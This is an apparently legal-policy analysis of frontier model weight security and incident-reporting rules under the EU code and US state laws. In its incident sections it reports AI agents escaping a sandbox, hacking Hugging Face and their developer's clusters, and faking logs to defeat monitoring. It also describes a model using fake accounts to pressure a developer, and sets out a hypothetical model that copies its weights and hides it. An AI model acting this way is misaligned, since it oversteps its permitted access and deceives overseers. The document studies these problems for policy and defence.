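*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the loss on Nvidia's newer B200 chips was only about 1–3% with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard software. The chips calculate at full speed in either case, but the machine has to encrypt each instruction it sends them, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, a program that sent 181 instructions separately at every step ran 2.4 times slower with the protection on, but only 4% slower when it bundled them together. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure, but they changed only the protection between paired runs on the same machine.

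Training is more expensive to protect because the system has to encrypt the data that chips constantly exchange. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% on eight chips. If a 10% loss held at full scale, it would add roughly $20 million to a $200 million training run. It may not hold, because the largest training runs use thousands of machines and they tested only one. They did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect.

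They also assumed that the hardware was secure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* points out that chip makers exclude physical attacks from those their trusted hardware is meant to withstand, and that some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (which include the B200) depends on a separate processor. A signatory therefore also needs the last measure in Appendix 4.2, which restricts entry to data centres and other sensitive sites to people who need it and requires regular inspections for intruders and unauthorized devices. The code does not specify how often to inspect, but for SL3, RAND suggests checking for intruders about every hour and for devices every month.

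These results affect when a developer can rely on the words "as appropriate" to leave out a measure. A leading developer could hardly call confidential computing inappropriate for serving a dangerous model when the overhead is 3%. It would have a better case for leaving confidential computing out of training, at least until someone publishes results from many machines.

### Who and what can reach the weights

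Software needs access to the weights to run the model, and some employees need it to improve the model. Appendix 4.3 commits signatories to authorizing only the software and people that need access, requiring multi-factor authentication, and reviewing access at least every six months. An engineer who changed teams the day after a review could keep access for almost six months. RAND's SL3 allows no permanent access, and Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its permissions expire automatically.

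A security team must also review any software interface to the weights for flaws and leaks, or the company must run automated reviews as strict as those for its other sensitive code. RAND notes that someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time.

Some researchers need more freedom than a restricted interface gives them. People who study how a model works internally often read the weights directly, and RAND found that popular software for this work gives full access to them. The code requires signatories to limit the number of people with such access but sets no maximum. RAND's SL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some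 wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. There may be good reasons for the code not to set a maximum, but without one, a company that let 500 people read the weights could also claim to have limited access.

### Limits on output

Caps on outgoing data, such as those Anthropic introduced in 2025, rely on weights being much larger than the answers a model gives. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that these caps are attractive because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, no matter how they broke in.

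The earlier calculation assumed a 2-terabyte file and a cap of 1 gigabyte per hour. The table extends it to three stricter caps from RAND's recommendations for SL5, SL4 and SL3, though RAND applied them to different parts of a company's systems. At 400 kilobytes per hour, for example, transferring the file out would take 5 million hours.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for the whole file (2 TB) | Time if a tenth is enough (200 GB) |
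|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per hour | 83 days | 8 days |
| 50 GB per month | 3 years and 4 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the file's size per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 570 years | 57 years |

The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that compression could shorten a theft from months to days. A company that bases its cap on the full file size will therefore overestimate how long it has to notice a theft.

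A cap can also easily be too loose. RAND suggested limiting the total output of researchers' code to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. It also suggested giving each researcher 1 gigabyte per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a 1-terabyte model, those accounts could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the weights.

Strict caps are even harder to apply when a model serves customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million users would receive 30 gigabytes a day, so normal use would send 2 terabytes out of the data centre every 67 days. Pictures and audio would add far more. A cap on total traffic therefore protects a research cluster much better than a popular product.

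*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers before they leave the server. Text generally compresses better than weights, so the company could lower the cap on outgoing data without cutting off its customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests also letting a message leave the server only if it matches an incoming request.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would not work and would seriously harm legitimate use. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls, many of which followed established practice. It expected to eventually reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

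The code does not require output limits or set a rate for them, so a signatory could use other methods or a high cap. But a cap that let the whole weights file out in an afternoon would do little to reduce the risk of theft, so it would probably fail the objective.

### Insiders and tampered data

Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased weights, and on those who can reach the systems that control that access. Signatories must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The code does not require signatories to repeat the checks, and a check made when someone joins the company won't catch an employee whom a foreign agency recruits two years later. RAND's SL3 calls for extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights.

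Private companies are also limited in what they can learn about their staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves open whether they can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states without government help.

To reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights, signatories must run models in sandboxes, closed environments that stop code run by a model from reaching other systems. Software companies have long used sandboxes to contain untrusted programs. Sandboxes are less well tested against models that are good at finding software flaws, and the August incident at OpenAI may have been a failure of this kind of isolation.

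The last insider measure is to check training data for signs of tampering, since planted text could sabotage the finished model. This is probably the least mature measure on the list. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls reliable detection an open research problem and considers the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A signatory can therefore perform the check and still know little about whether its data is clean. The standard proposes holding new data in a separate area until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it, but people can't read all of it, since even GPT-4's training data reportedly exceeded 10 terabytes.

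### Testing the defences

Appendix 4.5 is meant to ensure that the other measures work. It begins with regular security reviews by independent outsiders, but these apply only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company confident in its own security team could skip them. This seems a weak point, because a team that has overlooked a problem is not well placed to judge its own expertise. RAND required an outside review at SL2.

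The code also calls for frequent red-teaming of networks and buildings, but it does not specify who should stage the attacks or what access they should have. For SL3, RAND recommended an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the company's code, and with employee credentials to test what a dishonest insider might do.

Bug bounties are cheap and common. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the company recommended bounties and red-teaming during the drafting, and that many of its recommendations appear in the final text. HackerOne sells these services, but RAND, which had no such financial interest, also included bounties at SL2. Under the code, bounties cover only public-facing systems, so they are unlikely to reveal a flaw in a developer's internal weight storage.

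Periodic integrity testing of staff is more unusual, and the appendix does not describe the tests. A test might involve someone posing as a spy and offering an employee money to see whether the employee reports it. RAND placed such tests at SL4 and found it unclear how well they predict behaviour, though at least some seem to deter misconduct.

The remaining measures are standard. Signatories must give outsiders a secure way to report security problems, install tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices, and have a team that responds to the alerts. The code doesn't set a size for the team. The minimum in RAND's SL3 is two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles.

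### What RAND's SL3 adds

Every Security Goal must cover roughly the same attackers that SL3 should stop, so RAND's list of SL3 measures is a natural comparison.

| Subject | EU code, Appendix 4 | RAND, SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where weights may be | Anywhere, if registered and protected | A few central locations, on dedicated machines |
| Making a full copy | Access controls, and alerts for unmanaged devices | Approval by several people, including a senior executive |
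| People with broad access | Limited, with no number | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access |
| Suppliers | Not mentioned | As secure as the company itself if they could reach sensitive material |
| Decoys | Not mentioned | Fake weights that trigger an alarm |
| Layers of defence | Not mentioned | Two, each able to hold if the other fails |
| Trusted hardware for weights in use | As appropriate | Not until SL4 |
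| Integrity tests for staff | Periodic | Not until SL4 |

The most serious omission is probably a rule requiring approval by a second person. An engineer with valid access who wanted to steal the 2-terabyte file could copy it to another company machine, enter the copy in the register, and decrypt it there under the pretext of a research project. The listed measures do not require an alert for any of these steps. Output limits might slow the next step, but the code does not require them. If a colleague had to approve the copy first, the engineer would need an accomplice or a convincing lie. This control is also practical, since Anthropic already uses it.

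The lack of rules on suppliers also matters, because a developer could follow all 25 entries and still lose its weights through a contractor's software or a tampered chip. The omission of decoys matters less, since RAND itself reported that many experts consider them ineffective.

RAND's list is an imperfect benchmark because its experts disagreed over the details of SL3 and it dates from 2024, before much of the work on trusted hardware. The code was right to include that hardware at a lower security level than RAND did, because the cost of using it to serve customers has fallen so much.

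Despite these gaps, a signatory must still secure its model weights. Its Security Goal has to cover insiders, and a company that let one engineer copy the weights alone would struggle to explain how it meets that goal. The AI Office can also compare the Model Report with RAND's list and ask why the company has left out two-person approval, which the appendix does not list.

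## When unauthorized access to weights must be reported

A company that has signed the EU code must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that someone has stolen its model weights. California requires a report only if the theft has killed or injured someone, and New York and Illinois will apply the same condition from January 2027. Earlier bills in California and New York would have required reports even of thefts that hurt nobody.

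### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same definition. In the text of California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of these events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic ..."
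- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it

The injury condition in the first item is better read as applying to access, modification and exfiltration alike, because all three share one object, the weights, and the condition follows that object. A lawyer might argue that the condition applies only to exfiltration, so that developers must report every case of unauthorized access. That reading is weak because, when no one was injured, developers would oddly have to report an intruder who read the file but not one who took it.

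The injury can be as minor as one person's broken finger, but the definition does not specify how it must come about. If robbers broke a guard's arm while stealing a server that held weights, the theft would arguably have resulted in bodily injury, although the company could argue that the robbery, not the loss of the weights, injured the guard. If a hacker took the same file over the network without injuring anyone, the company would not have to report it.

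The provision on catastrophic risk does not fill this gap. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and that involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. When a human hacker copies the weights, the model does none of these things, so the theft does not qualify. This is true even though the theft might meet the damage threshold, since property can be intangible and a company might value its weights at over $1 billion.

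The answer is less clear if the hacker sends an AI agent to break in on its own, because that could be a cyberattack without meaningful oversight. Even then, the company still has its original file, so it is debatable whether it has lost $1 billion in property. Under the New York State Senate's text, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

The rule on urgent danger has the same weakness. If a critical safety incident threatens to kill or seriously injure someone very soon, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. If a thief stole the weights and announced an attack for the next day, any sensible developer would call the police, but this rule would not require it to warn anyone, because the theft would not count as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

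The state might still learn of a theft in other ways. According to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California protects certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A large developer could also promise in its framework to report every theft, and California could then enforce that promise.

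### How the injury condition arose

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft, escape or inadvertent release of weights, or unauthorized access to them, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. They would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had the same deadline and nearly the same list of incidents, and it required a report if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk.

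Earlier 2025 versions of SB 53 also covered unauthorized access to weights, and their modification or exfiltration, even if no one was injured. According to the digests in CalMatters, the bill at first required only large developers to report incidents, and they would have reported to the Attorney General. The enacted law requires every frontier developer to report to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois then adopted the enacted law's narrower definition of a reportable incident involving weights.

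The California and New York legislatures both declare timely reporting essential so that public authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". A stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is such a risk, so the injury condition fits poorly with the legislatures' findings, which do not explain it.

California's legislators may have wanted to avoid a flood of trivial reports. For example, an engineer who changes teams and then opens an old weights file out of habit may have gained unauthorized access, but an emergency office doesn't need to know about it. The legislators may also have worried that a state's collection of reports on successful break-ins would attract spies. New York's legislators probably wanted to match California, since their amendment brought much of the state's law into line with California's.

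None of these reasons made an injury condition necessary. The test in SB 1047 would probably have excluded the engineer's mistake and still covered a foreign state's theft of a dangerous model. Requiring an injury is a poor substitute for that test because any injury would usually come too late for the authorities to respond to the theft.

New York may be able to require developers to report weight thefts that have hurt nobody without passing a new statute. Its new office could not change the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it could perhaps use its rulemaking power to create a separate duty to report these thefts.

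### Theft as a serious incident in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the AI Office's code sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", even if no one is injured.

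The code defines exfiltration broadly, as access to weights "or associated assets", or their transfer, from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An intruder who opens the file without copying it has therefore exfiltrated the weights. The code lists exfiltration after "including", a word it uses to introduce a minimum, so every exfiltration seems to count as a serious breach, even one caused by an engineer's mistake. Signatories can match the detail of a report to the severity of the incident, so the report on such a mistake could be short.

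Stealing weights from the memory of a running server may fall outside this definition, because that memory is arguably not secure storage, but the theft would probably still be a serious cybersecurity breach. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one covers only the security commitment, so a signatory could lawfully stop applying the code's protections to such a model and still have to report its theft.

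The wording of Measure 9.3, however, leaves some doubt about whether its deadlines apply when someone steals the weights. The deadlines apply if the "involvement" of the signatory's model led to the breach, and they run from the day the signatory becomes aware of that involvement. This wording suits cases where the model hacked a bank or copied itself to another server, but it fits less well if a spy stole the weights, because the model did nothing to cause the theft. On a narrow reading, signatories would report only breaches that their models helped to cause.

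The narrow reading is hard to square with the code's definition, which expressly includes unauthorised actors. The brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" would also be pointless if only self-exfiltration counted. It seems better to treat a model as involved in the theft of its own weights. The five days would then start when the company learns that someone has taken or opened the weights. If the company knows only that an intruder entered its network, the five days would start once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the intruder reached the weights.

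The AI Act itself poses a more serious problem, because its definition of a serious incident does not list theft of weights. The definition in Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. It also refers to AI systems, not to the models inside them. Recital 115, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, does refer to models, but its wording, a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model", also fits theft poorly.

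The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline does not apply. The Act might offer some support for this argument, but the signatory would have to explain why the code has a deadline for exfiltration at all.

The Commission has rejected that argument in its guidance for model providers. The AI Office considers that the duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including exfiltration of the parameters, because such breaches may affect the provider's duties to reduce systemic risk and keep its model secure. The guidance is not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A court could still prefer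 the narrower definition in the Act, but a provider that did not report a theft would be taking a considerable risk.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems covers the reporting duty in Article 73 and expressly leaves out Article 55. It therefore does not settle when unauthorized access to weights must be reported.

A provider that has not signed the code must report "without undue delay" rather than within five days. The Commission's view that theft of weights is reportable applies to it too. If it waited three weeks, it would have to explain why that was not an undue delay when competitors that signed the code had promised to report within five days.

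### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury needed before a theft is reportable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Five days for exfiltration |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
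| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report |

California's reporting period is longer and starts later. A company that suspects an incident can argue that it has not yet discovered one, and can finish its investigation before the 15 days begin. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its managers are not yet convinced.

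Under New York's law, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company learns the relevant facts "or" when it determines that an incident has occurred, and the law doesn't specify which date governs. A company that learned the facts on Monday and made its determination on Friday might count its 72 hours from Friday. The earlier date seems the better answer, because otherwise a company could postpone the deadline by postponing its determination.

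In all three states, a theft counts as an incident only if it leads to an injury. The reporting period therefore starts only when the company knows, or has reason to believe, that the theft led to one.

The code's five days are presumably calendar days, because the code specifies "business days" elsewhere. Signatories have only two days to report if their model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. All these deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances, which the code does not define.

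### What the report contains

A state report can be very short. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Illinois requires the report to include the first three. A company does not have to describe how the thief gained access, which version of the model was taken, or whether anyone has fixed the vulnerability. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, so a researcher who found stolen weights online could report them.

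Reports under the code must contain much more. An initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company must note in the report anything it does not yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the incident. The requirement to include outputs suits cases such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice better than it suits theft, because a stolen model may not have produced any.

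An incident can count as "resolved" even though the thief still has the weights. For that, the company must have taken corrective measures to rectify the harm "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the company could treat the incident as resolved after repairing its security and judging what the thief might do. Its updates to the AI Office could therefore stop while the danger remains, unless it later linked its model to a new incident.

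The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Providers submit it through EU SEND, the Commission's system for confidential documents. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because a report that describes how a thief got past the company's defences also gives the AI Office evidence about whether they were adequate.

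### Who may see the report

The public cannot obtain incident reports under the states' freedom-of-information laws, but officials can share them within government. In California and Illinois, officials may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. New York's office may share reports with any other government body, and it "may consider" those risks but does not have to. It must also consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who, unlike Illinois's, does not receive them directly.

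California will publish yearly summaries of anonymized, aggregated information starting in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies train models of this size. If a summary mentioned a single theft that led to a death, journalists could probably work out whose model it was.

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. Neither the code nor the state laws require a company to warn other developers, although a thief who gets into one company may well try the same method on others.

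### Five invented cases

Suppose that a large frontier developer has signed the EU code and that all three state laws apply to it. The following events take place in 2027:

- **Silent theft.** A foreign intelligence service copies the weights in March, and the company finds traces of the copying in June. Nobody has been hurt.
- **Employee's copy.** An engineer who is allowed to work with the weights copies them to a private drive before joining a rival.
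- **Failed attempt.** Criminals enter the company's network with a stolen password, but the access controls stop them before they reach the weights.
- **Self-copying model.** During an ordinary programming task, a model copies its own weights to a rented server and edits the logs to hide this.
- **Delayed attack.** A thief takes the weights on 1 March, and the company notices that day. On 1 August a terrorist group uses the stolen model to make a nerve agent and kills 12 people. The company learns of the connection on 10 August.

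| Case | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent theft | No report | No report | No report | Report within five days of finding the traces |
| Employee's copy | No report | No report | No report | Report within five days |
| Failed attempt | No report | No report | No report | Possibly, as a breach of the network |
| Self-copying model | Probably, within 15 days | Probably, within 72 hours | Probably, within 72 hours | Report within five days |
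| Delayed attack | Probably, by 25 August | Probably, by 13 August | Probably, by 13 August | Theft by 6 March, deaths by 20 August |

The silent theft does not meet any other part of the state definition, because the foreign service did not need a frontier model to copy the file, and the company's own model neither deceived anyone nor escaped. The company would not have to report the theft of its best model to any of the three states unless another breach law required it.

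The engineer who took a copy of the weights home probably counts as an "unauthorised actor" under the code, because permission to use the weights at work did not include permission to take them home. The code also treats industrial spies who have infiltrated a company as insider threats, and such people often have valid passwords.

The criminals never reached the weights, so the failed attempt was not an exfiltration. It may still have been a serious cybersecurity breach, because they got into the network and the Commission's guidance covers breaches of a model's physical infrastructure. If the company had blocked them at the login page, there would have been no breach, but the event might have been a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can require the company to update its Model Report but does not start the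 five-day reporting period.

The state laws probably require the company to report the self-copying model under the provision on deception. The model edited the logs to defeat the company's monitoring, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes evading a developer's control. If the model had copied itself openly through an unprotected connection, there might have been no deception and so no duty to report. There might also have been no duty if it had hidden the copy during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A large developer might still have to mention the episode in the internal risk summaries it sends to the states, usually every three months.

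In the delayed attack, the states' reporting duty depends on whether the theft "results in" the deaths. The company could argue that the deaths resulted from the terrorists' own choice five months later. This argument seems weak, because preventing misuse of a stolen model is one of the main reasons for guarding weights. If more than 50 people died, the company would find it harder to dispute the duty, since the attack would probably also count as harm from a catastrophic risk, which can arise from a developer's "storage" of a model.

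But the company may never learn that its model played a part. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines and leaves no logs with the developer, so only investigators who seized those machines might find it. Under the state laws, the company had no duty to report the theft in March, so those investigators might not know the model had been stolen.

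## Recent incidents and other breach reporting laws

In 2026, AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems several times. California's incident rule covered none of the cases reviewed by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and no company has said that any of these cases involved stolen weights. A silent theft of weights would also fall outside the state laws, but older laws on securities, critical infrastructure and network security might require a developer to report it.

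### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case led OpenAI to change its research systems in August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the case to training runs in May, when agents built on an unreleased model began leaving each other messages in Artifactory. This service supplied software packages to isolated machines and was the one permitted exception to OpenAI's network restrictions. By 26 May, an agent had used it to reach the internet.

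In early July the agents' traffic took the service offline. Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The agents soon found new flaws. They were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with some tasks that may have no known solution, and they looked for answers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Between 10 and 12 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack.

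Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. The Record reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

Between 13 and 19 July, the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they reached credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI's summary does not report that they opened or copied any model weights. It mentions weights only when describing the response, which included quarantining those of the model mainly responsible.

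### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was injured, which rules out the provisions on weights and loss of control, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. Only the provision on models that deceive their developer could still apply. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits this provision from its summary of reportable incidents.

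Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the provision to the facts known in July. They thought one could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the behaviour fell outside "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. The requirement that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the incident had caused little financial harm and no injuries.

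The official's answer was defensible on 10 August but became harder to defend after OpenAI and METR published findings on 26 August that strengthen the case for a report. Mission Local writes that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The misconduct also began during training, so it was not confined to an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the law when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. On catastrophic risk, OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

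Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, because the bill's list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the bill also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

The EU code is clearer, and it probably required OpenAI to report the incident. Signatories, including OpenAI, must report a cyberattack involving their model within five days, so the deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act regulates models placed on the market, and that the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. However, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also copied private data from Hugging Face. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether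 OpenAI sent one. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

### Intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. The models mostly mistook their real targets for part of the exercise. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

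Again, nobody was hurt. The deception provision fits this case less well than OpenAI's, because the models used an open connection and Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt to escape. The weights also seem to have been safer than OpenAI's, because the tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, and Anthropic says Claude did not exfiltrate itself.

A later case fails a different condition of the state laws, which cover deception only when it is "against the frontier developer". In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model had used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The maintainer was an outsider, so this deception does not count.

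### Access to a restricted model

The best-known case of unauthorised access to a restricted frontier model involves Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A few members of a private online forum gained access the same day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They kept using it regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and, as The Next Web reports, had no evidence that the access extended further.

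The public accounts describe people using the model, not taking its files. Such access is a serious failure for a model considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic could end it by cutting off the connection, but that would not stop someone from running a stolen copy.

The state definition of an incident requires access to "weights". If the group had that access because the server reads the weights to produce every answer, as a lawyer could argue, then every paying customer has it too, and the word "weights" would add nothing to the definition. Under the EU code, the group's access was probably not exfiltration, because nobody reached the weights in secure storage. It might still have been a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on how the group got in and what else it could reach.

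eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September warning that six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation. These campaigns did not involve the theft of weights either.

### Why silence is weak evidence

No company has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026, but that does not show that none occurred. When a thief copies weights, the developer is the main victim and may be the only one who knows, so there may be no outside pressure to disclose it. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish embarrassing details about other failures, but both had outside prompting. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure.

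Voluntary disclosure has also been incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local describes the incident as previously undisclosed. OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigate the Hugging Face incident, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents' push into OpenAI's own network, which matters most for the security of weights, happened almost entirely after that period. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the agents had done in its network, but as the company's adviser.

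Intrusions can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company did not find them until 24 July. It had reached two victims by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what it meant.

Arnold and Llerena argue that theft of a model should be reportable even if it has caused no harm. More broadly, they object that the state laws require a company to establish deception or increased risk before it reports, when reports are meant to help the authorities find that out. This seems right, especially for theft, since a developer can rarely know what a thief will do with the weights.

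### Three general laws

Suppose again that a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights and nobody is hurt. California's general data breach law would not require the developer to report the theft, because it protects personal information, and weights are not ordinarily personal information. Three other laws might require a report.

| Law | Developers covered | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who learns of it |
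|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule, Form 8-K | Companies with registered securities | A cybersecurity incident that the company finds material | Four business days after that finding | Investors and the public |
| US critical infrastructure act, as proposed in 2024 | Probably all large developers | A substantial loss of confidentiality, among other events | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |
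| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud providers, social networks and some others | A significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report a month later | National authority or response team |

**Securities law.** Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are publicly traded, so the 8-K rule applies to them. In late 2025 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were preparing to sell shares to the public. The rule applies to each company once its registration takes effect.

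An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a model would almost certainly be material for a company whose main asset is that model. Alphabet could more easily argue that such a theft was immaterial, because the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra was about 0.06% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $350 billion. But training cost is a poor measure of the harm to Alphabet's competitive position, and the Securities and Exchange Commission expects companies to consider that kind of harm too.

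The deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not from the theft or its discovery. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". If it took ten days, investors would learn of the theft about two weeks after its discovery. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety, which is quite likely when the thief is a foreign state.

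The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns. If someone stole a private developer's weights from a listed company's cloud, the cloud company would have to consider whether the theft was material to its own investors. The theft might not meet that test even if it were disastrous for the developer.

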